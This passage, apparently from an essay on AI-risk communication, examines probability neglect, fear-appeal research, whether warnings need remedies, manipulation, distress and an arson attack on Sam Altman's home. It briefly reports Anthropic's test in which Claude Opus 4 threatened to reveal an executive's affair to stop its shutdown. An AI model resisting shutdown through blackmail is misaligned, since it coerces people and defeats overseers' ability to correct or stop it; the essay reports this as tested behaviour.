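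People can also be insensitive to probability without being frightened. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Most of us don't know how to compare such small probabilities. But the main dispute about AI is over much larger probabilities, such as 1%, 10% and 95%, and the people facing the $20 penalty could tell 1% from 99%.

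### How warnings leave probability out

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of real warnings. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests. Several features of these excerpts make it easy to forget about probability.

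Some warnings about AI catastrophe use "could" and "may" without numbers. The Center for AI Safety's paper warns that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". "May" here could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Such words convey only that something is possible, which is enough to cause fear if Loewenstein and colleagues are right. An advocate who believes the chance is 10% but says only "could" leaves out the estimate his audience most needs.

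Some advocates have no probability estimate to give. Sunstein accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, it may be sensible to focus on the worst case. Even then, an advocate can usually say something about likelihood, such as "I can't give you a figure, but I'd be surprised if it were below 1%."

Warnings often leave out the date too. The New York Times article describes the danger Hinton fears for humanity as "down the road", while the Center for AI Safety's paper suggests that time is running out. A 10% chance of catastrophe is about 2.6% a year if it covers the period to the end of 2030, but about 0.14% a year if it covers the period to 2100. Someone who hears no date may assume the nearer one, and people fear a harm more when they expect it sooner. Volunteers told to expect a shock in three minutes had faster heart rates than those told to expect it in twelve.

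The blackmail story is probably the most memorable passage in the packet. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails and threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its 5 p.m. shutdown. Anthropic explained that the scenario was artificial and that it knew of no such case in real use, but readers are more likely to remember the affair than these caveats.

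Each detail added to an invented story of catastrophe makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose Ben tells a story about a stolen virus and a failing power grid, which might account for a hundredth of his 10%, or 0.1%. His listeners may fear it as though its probability were the full 10%. A critic can make the opposite mistake by showing that the story is far-fetched and concluding that there is nothing to fear, even though the other ways a catastrophe could happen still add up to 9.9%.

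Film conveys images much better than odds. To show a 10% chance, Ben would have to film nine other families who are still alive the next morning, and few people would want to watch that. Film may even affect decisions unrelated to its subject. Welch, one of the psychologists behind *Risk as Feelings*, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. A third agreed, compared with only 6% of those who had just watched two minutes of *The Shining*.

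That experiment had only 62 students, and larger ones cast doubt on such effects. Alempaki reports a series with over 1,900 participants in which recalling or undergoing a good or bad experience had no systematic effect on people's willingness to take risks. But those experiments tested emotions left over from an unrelated experience, whereas Ben's film frightens people about the thing they have to judge.

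### A warning rewritten

Suppose Ben writes this for his film's website:

> Tonight, in a building you have never heard of, a machine is becoming smarter than the people who made it. It could all be over by morning. First the lights go out, then the phones. Then a virus no doctor has seen is in the air of every city, and your daughter is calling for you in the dark. The clock is ticking.

He could write this instead:

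> We think there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill almost everyone by 2050. In nine of ten versions of your daughter's life, AI doesn't kill her. In the tenth she dies young, and so do you, and so does everyone who would have remembered her. The cause might be a virus, or something nobody has thought of yet. We put the chance that high because companies are racing to build systems they don't know how to control.

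The second version is still frightening, but if Ben changed his estimate, he would have to change the picture as well as the number. At 1%, the reader would have to imagine a hundred lives and losing one of them. Ben could publish the first version unchanged whether he believed the chance was 1% or 95%. If fear responds to pictures, it makes sense to show the probability in the picture.

Explaining the size of a risk may not fully correct people's sense of threat. Sunstein describes research by Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. Outrage affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers explained the risk by comparing it with normal levels, outrage still mattered about as much as a 2,000-fold difference. Outrage differs from fear, but many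 people who warn about AI arouse both by accusing companies of gambling with other people's lives.

Ben might also add that other people's estimates range from under 1% to near-certainty. That would be fairer to the reader, but it might not make her calmer. When Viscusi showed people conflicting accounts of a risk, one from government and one from industry, they gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever side it came from. If Ben gives a range, he should probably explain why he rejects the top of it.

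### Evidence from AI audiences

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a member of the physics department who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that surveyed audience members' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

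The change was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still think a catastrophe was unlikely.

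Kestin and Soares think that people were updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But fear can also make people more confident. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers had the most to learn from the arguments, but they may also have been the easiest to frighten.

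The survey had no control group, such as people who read the same arguments in a dry summary. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question, though that question didn't assume unimpeded development.

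Even a better sample would not have revealed probability neglect, because nobody measured fear. Sunstein distinguishes neglect from the tendency to judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. The talk could have had that second effect, which would have appeared in the survey as a higher estimate. A woman showing neglect, however, might answer 50% both times and go home terrified, and the talk would have terrified her just as much if she had thought the chance was 5%.

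The Doomsday experiment has a better design in one respect, because Hou and colleagues assigned people to packets at random. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and they found little sign that it does. They included the Doomsday packet to check whether a single reading session could change views at all, and it did. Among the 97 readers they analysed, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both measures rose slightly among people who read neutral explanations of AI.

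The result for loss of control, the topic closest to catastrophe, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and agreement fell in every group, though least among the Doomsday readers.

None of this shows whether fear replaced reasoning. The readers had to pass a comprehension test, so they had understood what they read. Someone who learns that AI models have attempted blackmail in tests has a reason to trust safety testing less. The warnings gave no probability that readers could have neglected, and nobody asked the readers how afraid they were or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

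A better test would randomly give each person one of four warnings. Two would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and two at 50%, and one of each pair would describe the catastrophe vividly. It would be good evidence of probability neglect if people who read the vivid warnings were about equally afraid at 1% and 50%, while people who read the plain ones were more afraid at 50%. If vividness made everyone more afraid but didn't change the difference in fear between 1% and 50%, the warnings might still be too frightening, but readers would still be taking probability into account.

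### The case for arousing emotion

An advocate could object that people who feel nothing neglect probability too. Sunstein mentions a study that told people their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. Ninety per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. They had apparently rounded the risk down to zero, although over 50,000 trips it comes to more than 1%. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest this is because floods don't make people anxious enough. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that patients made bad decisions about risk when brain damage had blunted their emotional reactions but left their reasoning largely intact. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that the damage may have affected those decisions in some other way.

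Sunstein therefore recommends that a government trying to raise concern about a genuine danger draw attention to the worst case instead of emphasizing statistics. In the later *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he repeats that people who focus on the worst case are likely to try to avoid it, but warns that overreaction can also be a serious problem.

The advocate is right that some emotion is usually necessary. Someone who shrugs at a 10% risk doesn't understand it better than someone who is afraid. Fear can also make people want to find out more, as in Blatter's plane-crash case. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that people deciding whether to buy a warranty consider the chance of a breakdown only if somebody tells them what it is. So an advocate who frightens people and also gives them a figure may get them to think harder about the probability. If he gives no figure, they will probably decide without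 considering it.

Sunstein's advice to play down the statistics seems wrong for AI, though. It suits a danger whose size the government already knows, when the only problem is public indifference. But people disagree about how large the danger from AI is. An official who shows the worst case without giving its probability is asking the public to accept his estimate without telling them what it is.

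### When the fear doesn't fit

Suppose Nora watches Ben's film and becomes as frightened as someone with a terminal diagnosis, and would have been just as frightened if the chance of catastrophe were 1%. If 10% is the right figure, some fear is fitting, but hers is too strong to be fitting because she has neglected probability.

If the right figure were 95%, Nora's same fear would fit, but only by luck. There would still be a fault in how it responds to evidence, because Nora, like the viewers of Ada's clock film, would have no way to adjust her fear if the chance fell.

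Attention complicates this a little. If D'Arms is right that attention is part of a fear's size, a fear that takes up all of someone's attention, as Tony's did, is unfitting unless the danger merits that much. But Nora could give AI the right amount of attention and direct all of it at the family in the film. Her fear might then fit a 10% chance, though she would be attending to the wrong thing. Noggle's norms for attention would also count that against Ben if he had intended it.

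Losing sight of probability would matter most when Nora had to decide what to support. Viscusi and Magat found that people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the larger cut prevents twice as many poisonings. Nora might likewise turn down a treaty that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, because the family could still die. She might give her money to a group that promises to end the danger completely but has only a 1% chance of succeeding, which would reduce the overall risk only to 9.9%.

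## Whether a warning must offer a remedy

Nora leaves Ben's film wanting to know what she can do, which the film didn't explain. People might complain that a warning like this is ineffective, unkind or manipulative. Critics of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, could have meant any of these when they said he offered no remedy. The complaints need separate answers because a warning can have one of these faults without the others. A doctor who gives a patient a terminal diagnosis in a crowded corridor is unkind but doesn't manipulate him, while a fraud may be kind to the same patient and still manipulate him into buying a useless cure.

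### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

People who think such warnings don't work often rely on the extended parallel process model, a theory of fear appeals by the communication researcher Kim Witte. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains it with the example of skin cancer.

Someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing. In 1988 American officials urged most households to test for radon. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because few felt threatened.

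If the threat seems serious, the person being warned then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can do it (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on what she already believes.

She then weighs efficacy against threat. As long as she thinks she can cope, she tries to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. Once the threat seems more than she can handle, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the risk or turn against whoever is warning her. Witte calls this switch the critical point. Making the message more frightening should therefore increase sunscreen use up to that point and denial beyond it.

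Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgments of threat and efficacy lead them to accept it. If so, an advocate who wants Nora to act should try to convince her that the danger is grave and that something would reduce it. Terrifying her may lead her to reject the warning.

Witte counts feeling manipulated as one of the ways people control their fear. An advocate could abuse this idea by telling all critics that they feel manipulated only because they are frightened. That may sometimes be true, but people who feel manipulated by Ben are right.

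Witte thinks efficacy is lowest for dangers that people dread and poorly understand, such as nuclear accidents. AI catastrophe is probably one of them. After Chernobyl, European authorities reassured people that their own reactors were safe. But when pollsters asked people near two French nuclear stations what they wanted to know, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

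### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

Witte and Allen pooled many experiments in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also gave people good reason to believe they could do something effective about the threat, and produced the most defensiveness when it gave them little.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with over 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). Roughly, if you picked one person who had received the frightening message and one who hadn't, the first would be closer to what the message recommended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

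Researchers have tested two versions of the claim that fear needs a remedy. In the strong version, a frightening message without an efficacy statement pushes people away from the recommendation, while in the weak version it only does less good than it would with one. The results supported only the weak version.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked separately at statements that the remedy works and statements that people can carry it out. The two meta-analyses are not independent, because Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

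| Meta-analysis | What the frightening message included | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | A statement that the remedy works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing on whether it works | 0.18 | 60 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Doubts about whether it works | 0.23 | 17 |
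| Bigsby and Albarracín | A statement that people can do it | 0.29 | 44 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing on whether they can | 0.31 | 104 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | A statement that it is hard to do | 0.09 | 10 |

Telling people that the remedy works seems to help, but telling them that they can carry it out seems to add nothing. That contradicts Witte's model and an earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which concluded that self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out the remedy, is especially important. By Bigsby and Albarracín's conversion, Witte and Allen found almost equal effects on behaviour for the two kinds of statement, 0.26 and 0.25. But only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied self-efficacy by itself, so it is too early to dismiss self-efficacy.

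Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) are much more pessimistic, holding that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances" and that people with low efficacy react defensively. According to a published reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, they argue mainly that no convincing experiment shows a fear appeal changing health behaviour in people who lack self-efficacy, and that smokers lack self-efficacy for quitting.

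Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Tannenbaum and colleagues' main figures average attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and saying you will do something is easier than doing it. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11, which could have been due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus.

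Tannenbaum and colleagues found a clear effect on behaviour when messages stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to happen to the reader. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm was, as Ben's film does, had no reliable effect.

Averages can also hide experiments in which a message backfired. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when it called getting help difficult and 1.40 when it called getting help easy, though only 22 people took part in each comparison. But in an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, a frightening message with no efficacy statement had an effect of 1.42. So ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide for health communicators, is fair in warning that messages without a remedy can backfire, though it would not be fair to say that they usually do.

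However, the meta-analyses may give too favorable a picture of warnings about AI. Someone who sees a frightening advertisement about smoking already knows the remedy, even if the advertisement leaves it out, but most people who see Ben's film know of no remedy for AI catastrophe. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. For the few about the environment, where one person's actions rarely solve the problem, the effect was only 0.06.

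### An experiment with AI warnings

A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, tested warnings about AI itself. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. The control group read no article on AI risk. Each of the other groups read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

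The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The effect might have been larger if people had not found the fear article less credible.

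All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary beneath Johanna's post nevertheless included the claim that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". People who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, as did people who thought regulation would be effective and people who found their article credible.

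The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Feeling fear was associated with more support for the pause, and feeling hope with less. Both the fear article and the hope article slightly increased people's intentions to read about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the following six months.

The mixed article, which described the threat and then what people were doing about it, didn't have the largest effect on any outcome that Johanna reports, although Witte's model would seem to favour it. The fear article didn't backfire either. One reason may be that the survey itself supplied remedies, by asking people about a federal agency and a pause just after they had read about the danger. A warning with no remedy may work well enough if somebody else proposes one soon afterwards.

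The results also suggest that hope affects which remedies people support. If hope makes people less willing to support a pause, an advocate who adds a hopeful paragraph about safety research may steer readers towards milder measures, perhaps without meaning to.

Johanna asks readers to be cautious. This was a first study, done over one summer, that tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and choosing the statistical analyses was difficult. Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, pointed out in a reply that there was only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. The links between fear and policy support are even weaker evidence, because people who already worried about AI may have both felt more afraid and wanted a pause.

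### Letters from 2050

Stronger feelings don't always lead to more action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents descriptions of two climates in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report. Others read an AI-written letter in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, using the child's name and age.

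Parents who read a letter from their own child or from a stranger felt more empathy for people in 2050, by about 0.6 points on average. But they supported climate policy no more than the parents who read the report, and the letters had no detectable effect on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter worked no better than the stranger's.

The letters didn't make parents more afraid, so this isn't evidence against frightening people. Parents who were more afraid did tend to support climate policy more, but the experiment can't show whether their fear was the cause. The letters did make the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letter and 0.30 after the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, a vivid message can describe a remedy and still leave people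 less confident that anyone will adopt it.

The final sample of 1,654 parents included only those who had opened both futures. There were 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so more parents may have given up on the letters. If those who left were the least interested, the letters should have looked more effective than they were, but they still appeared to have no effect.

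### When the remedy is a treaty

Sunscreen protects the person who wears it whether or not her neighbours wear it too, but nobody can protect herself from human extinction on her own. If the remedy is a treaty, efficacy depends on whether the treaty would work, whether governments could agree on it and enforce it, and whether the audience can influence them. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed together. Someone may hold that belief while thinking her own contribution is negligible, or think her contribution matters while doubting that the group can succeed.

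An advocate who answers only one of these questions can easily seem to have answered them all. Suppose the treaty that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3% has only a 20% chance of coming into force. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 8.6%. If the advocate tells Nora only that "a treaty would cut the risk to 3%", the statement is true but will probably leave her too hopeful.

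Nora also does not need to be confident of success to act. Suppose a letter from her would raise by one in a million the chance of passing the law that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Her letter will almost certainly make no difference, but it saves 80 lives in expectation. An advocate can tell her this without pretending that her letter will decide the vote. More confidence might even make her less likely to act, since people who are sure that governments will deal with a problem have less reason to write to them.

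Witte's categories don't fit political remedies well. She suggests that angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor may be a way of controlling their fear. But if the protests close the reactor, they have controlled the danger. Researchers who count only private precautions as useful action would misjudge many people who are afraid of AI, because protesting, voting and writing to legislators are most of what they can do.

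Low collective efficacy could be especially harmful among people working on the problem. Haggstrom (2024) argues that too much optimism may encourage decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, and that too much pessimism may lead researchers, decision-makers and the public to give up. He became concerned about pessimism after Yudkowsky published a very bleak post called "Death with Dignity" in 2022, because many AI safety researchers admired Yudkowsky. But if Yudkowsky's estimate was honest, the remedy for their discouragement was to find a mistake in his argument or to explain why a small chance of success is worth working for. Asking him to sound more hopeful than he was would have made his readers' fear less accurate.

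A forum essay, *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, proposes that people take a crisis seriously only if it is plausible, would have massive consequences and is not inevitable. This may well be how people ration their attention. But it would be a mistake to use these conditions to judge how bad a crisis is, because a disaster is worse if nobody can prevent it.

### Whether it is unkind

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum called tcelferact found posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" very hard to read, and used the forum less because of them. The user suspected that some people spread anxiety to relieve their own, and suggested that anyone writing a pessimistic post should ask what action they are calling for. Yudkowsky's article for *Time* magazine was harrowing, but it passed this test because he asked readers to support particular policies. Still, tcelferact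 didn't want anyone to censor a realistic assessment.

One user objected that knowing what is true matters more than the emotional climate. Another suggested labelling pessimistic posts by whether they were actionable, so that overwhelmed readers could see fewer of them. tcelferact answered that there was something wrong with letting people filter out only the bad news about AI.

That answer also shows the limits of tcelferact's proposal. Suppose ten findings appear in a month, five encouraging and five alarming, and nobody can yet act on three of the alarming ones. If people post only the alarming findings that call for action, readers will see five encouraging findings and two alarming ones, and will conclude that AI is safer than the evidence suggests. tcelferact's question is worth asking before choosing a title or repeating old bad news, but the answer shouldn't determine whether people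 post new evidence.

Geoffrey Miller, another user, replied that some unpleasant emotions are more useful than others. Despair and resignation make people passive, while anger and moral outrage can bring them together against a threat. He admitted that outrage can also lead to tribalism and violence and make objective analysis harder. tcelferact was willing to accept outrage if the writer also explained what readers could do. But outrage must also be fitting, which it is if AI companies are wrongly endangering people, and the uselessness of despair is not a reason to believe that they are.

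Telling people about a danger may be kind even when there is no remedy. Many dying patients want to know the truth so that they can settle their affairs and say goodbye. A good doctor finds out how much the patient wants to know, chooses a private room and stays to answer questions. An advocate who has no remedy to offer could also be kind in a careful conversation with an adult who has asked for his honest opinion. An advocate who posts a countdown to extinction where children will see it takes none of this care, and his message would be unkind even if he added a link to a petition.

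### Whether it is manipulative

Fear can fit a danger that has no remedy, as in Fritz's case of the child with the dangerous toy. If Ada tells people there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and that she knows of nothing they can do about it, she is inviting fear she thinks is fitting, and she isn't tricking anyone. Their fear may lack an urge to act, but Mason allows that an emotion can lack one without being defective. Also, somebody usually has to describe a problem before anyone can look for a solution.

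In *From Emotion to Expression*, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026) report that communication researchers don't consider fear manipulative if a speaker uses it carefully and includes helpful information. This reasonably describes good practice, but it doesn't follow that a warning becomes manipulative when there is no helpful information to include.

But a speaker who knows of a remedy can mislead people by hiding it. Suppose an astronomer announces that an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the earth, but doesn't mention a spacecraft that is ready to deflect it and would succeed nine times out of ten. The real chance of an impact is 1%, so he has made people far more afraid than they should be. Ben would be doing the same if he left out a safety measure that he expected to work. The head of an AI company could also warn that AI might kill everyone and conclude that a careful company like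 his must build it first, without mentioning that governments could stop everyone from building it. His listeners might be right about the danger and still support the wrong response.

Inventing a remedy misleads people in the opposite direction. If Ben ends his film with "Sign our petition and your family will be safe", Nora, who was too afraid before, may sign it and then not be afraid enough. Research on fear appeals adds to the temptation to invent a remedy, because Bigsby and Albarracín advise communicators always to say that the remedy works. That is good advice for tetanus vaccines, which do work, but nobody knows whether any particular AI treaty would. An advocate who follows the advice therefore has to say how uncertain the remedy is, even if that makes the message less persuasive.

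A speaker can also mention a real remedy and use fear to stop people comparing it with others. Political scientists call it "securitization" when someone presents an issue as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. Shankaran and colleagues explain that this can bypass normal political discussion, and give the example of American leaders who used fear of terrorism to expand executive power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose Ben shows his film to legislators and asks them to vote an hour later for a bill that bans all large AI systems. A licensing bill might reduce the risk by nearly as much at a fraction of the cost, but none of them is thinking about it. On Noggle's account, this is manipulative if Ben knows that the licensing bill is relevant and wants the legislators' fear to keep it out of their minds. A lobbyist who opposes both bills could do the same by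 telling the legislators that any delay will let China win.

Hurry is sometimes justified, because some dangers, such as a building fire, leave little time. It helps to ask where the deadline comes from. An engineer who says that a dangerous system goes live at midnight is reporting a deadline that the legislators can check. If Ben chose ten o'clock because he was afraid that someone would read the licensing bill over lunch, the deadline comes from him rather than from the danger.

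## When fitting fear does harm, and when calm warnings mislead

Ada tells an audience that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, explains how she arrived at the figure and describes a treaty that might lower it. Her listeners are frightened, and their fear is fitting. But one of them sleeps badly for the next month, stops making plans and quarrels with his wife about whether to have children. It may have been wrong to frighten him, even though Ada was honest.

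### What fear does to people

*Inducing Fear* (Harbin, 2020) points out that serious fear is a form of suffering. Harbin means lasting fear for oneself, one's family or one's surroundings, not the fear people enjoy in horror films or on roller coasters. Serious fear can also damage judgement. She cites research in which frightened people avoided risks more and became more pessimistic about the future, and a study by Chanel and Chichilnisky in which fear made some people focus excessively on possible catastrophes. Frightened people can also become more suspicious of others, including people unconnected with the danger.

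Fear can also disorient people. Harbin uses "disorientation" for a lasting experience that makes it hard to go on, as bereavement often does. A disoriented person struggles to make plans or feel confident in what she is doing. One of Harbin's examples is the fear many Americans felt in 2017 and 2018, when their government tried to repeal the law that had given millions of them health insurance. The full repeal failed, but until then they couldn't know whether their families would be able to afford medical care. Warnings about AI could easily have a similar effect on a student who is deciding whether to spend seven years training as a doctor.

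Other fears make people more decisive. Harbin mentions a Black man whose fear of the police leads him to be vigilant around them and to teach his children to be wary. But fear can make people sure of what to do before it is clear that they are right. Someone who gives up his job to campaign against AI may feel calmer than he has for years, but his calm is not evidence that he made a good decision.

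### When it is acceptable to frighten someone

Harbin compares frightening people to vaccinating a baby. The injection hurts, so it needs a justification, and protection from disease provides one. Likewise, deliberately frightening someone is blameworthy unless something outweighs the suffering and the possible damage to her judgement. Malice doesn't justify it, as when a man makes his girlfriend afraid of failure so that she won't apply for a promotion. Neither does self-interest. Harbin imagines a father who feeds his daughter's worry that her partner will leave her, because he is afraid of losing her himself.

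Harbin thinks it may be acceptable to frighten a younger brother away from hard drugs, but only if the motive is concern for him, and depending on how things actually turn out for him. Even then, she recommends extreme caution because people's reactions are hard to predict. She also doubts that anyone can justify frightening a person merely because he is less afraid than he should be. If a friend has no fear of COVID-19 but takes sensible precautions, perhaps nobody can insist that he feel afraid.

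Harbin is writing about families and friends, so her conditions need some adjustment for public warnings. An advocate who frightens a legislator usually does it for everybody's sake, so the outcome for the legislator can't be all that matters. Judging by actual outcomes also seems too harsh, since it would put Ada at fault if her warning harmed a listener whose illness she couldn't have known about. It is fairer to judge her by what she had reason to expect.

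Suppose Ada's video would make 10,000 people sleep badly for a month, but would also raise the law's chance of passing by one in ten thousand. Because the law would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, the video would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which most people would think worth the lost sleep. But if a gentler video would help the law just as much, nothing justifies the lost sleep. Harbin's conditions probably matter most when advocates choose between warnings or audiences, and less often when they decide whether to warn anyone.

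People who respond to epidemics face a similar choice. One person interviewed for *An hourglass model for conceptualising stigma in infectious disease outbreaks* thought that people must hear the truth even when it is scary, but that scaring them intentionally is unethical and doesn't work. Experiments on fear appeals suggest that it sometimes does work. The distinction between telling people a scary truth and trying to scare them is still useful. To tell which she is doing, an advocate can ask herself whether she would be disappointed if her listeners understood everything, acted sensibly and felt fine. Ada wouldn't be disappointed, but Ben might think his film had failed.

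### Distress among people who follow AI risk

There is little systematic evidence about how much distress these warnings cause, but some people, including tcelferact, have described their own. A biomedicine graduate who had read about AI risk almost constantly since 2023 wrote online that the headlines caused dread that was hard to express. The graduate also thought that most people lose interest once they believe they can't influence anything. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that even someone very bad at organizing had managed to start a local chapter.

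Such accounts don't show how common the distress is. They also can't show whether the warnings caused it, because anxious people may look for frightening news. An experiment like Johanna's would help if participants also reported, a month later, how they had been sleeping.

People have some control over how afraid they are. In *Oppressive Fear*, Emerick describes a man deciding whether to join his co-workers for drinks, knowing they will spend the evening complaining about a colleague who makes him angry. He could stay home, and people can avoid upsetting news in the same way, though Emerick adds that they also have some obligation to stay informed. This control has limits, and someone who can't stop thinking about a problem at three in the morning has no duty to stop. This suggests that readers can reasonably check the AI news once a week, and that advocates shouldn't send them alerts at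 midnight.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Frightened people can also harm others. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. The authorities allege that he was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, and that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*). Nobody was hurt at either place.

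According to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about the risk from AI and "our impending extinction". The authorities say he had also written that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court the document listed the names and addresses of AI executives. He faces state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and federal charges over the device.

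In April, his lawyers told reporters that he was having an acute mental health crisis and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. ABC7 San Francisco reported that by July his lawyer attributed his actions to acute psychosis, for which he was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

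Even if every allegation is true, warnings about AI may not have caused the attack. Fear of extinction may have determined whom he attacked without being the reason he attacked anyone. A man in a psychotic state might have found another target if he had never heard of AI risk. A great many people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody, so a single case can't show whether, or by how much, the warnings increase the risk of violence.

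But advocates can be responsible for a risk without having caused a particular crime. Anyone who addresses millions of people can expect a few of them to be unstable or attracted to violence. PauseAI stated that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Given this, it is hard to see what PauseAI should have done differently, except perhaps ask him what he meant by that message.

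Rodriguez and colleagues also report that groups which had issued grave warnings condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs one of them, the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place" in the conversation about AI. He was right, but this may not persuade someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family, because he may see violence as self-defence. Advocates should explain why he is wrong even if the danger is as great as they say. A disputed estimate doesn't give a private citizen the right to kill anybody. Killing an executive also wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals, and it would make the governments needed for a treaty less willing to listen to anyone who warns about AI.

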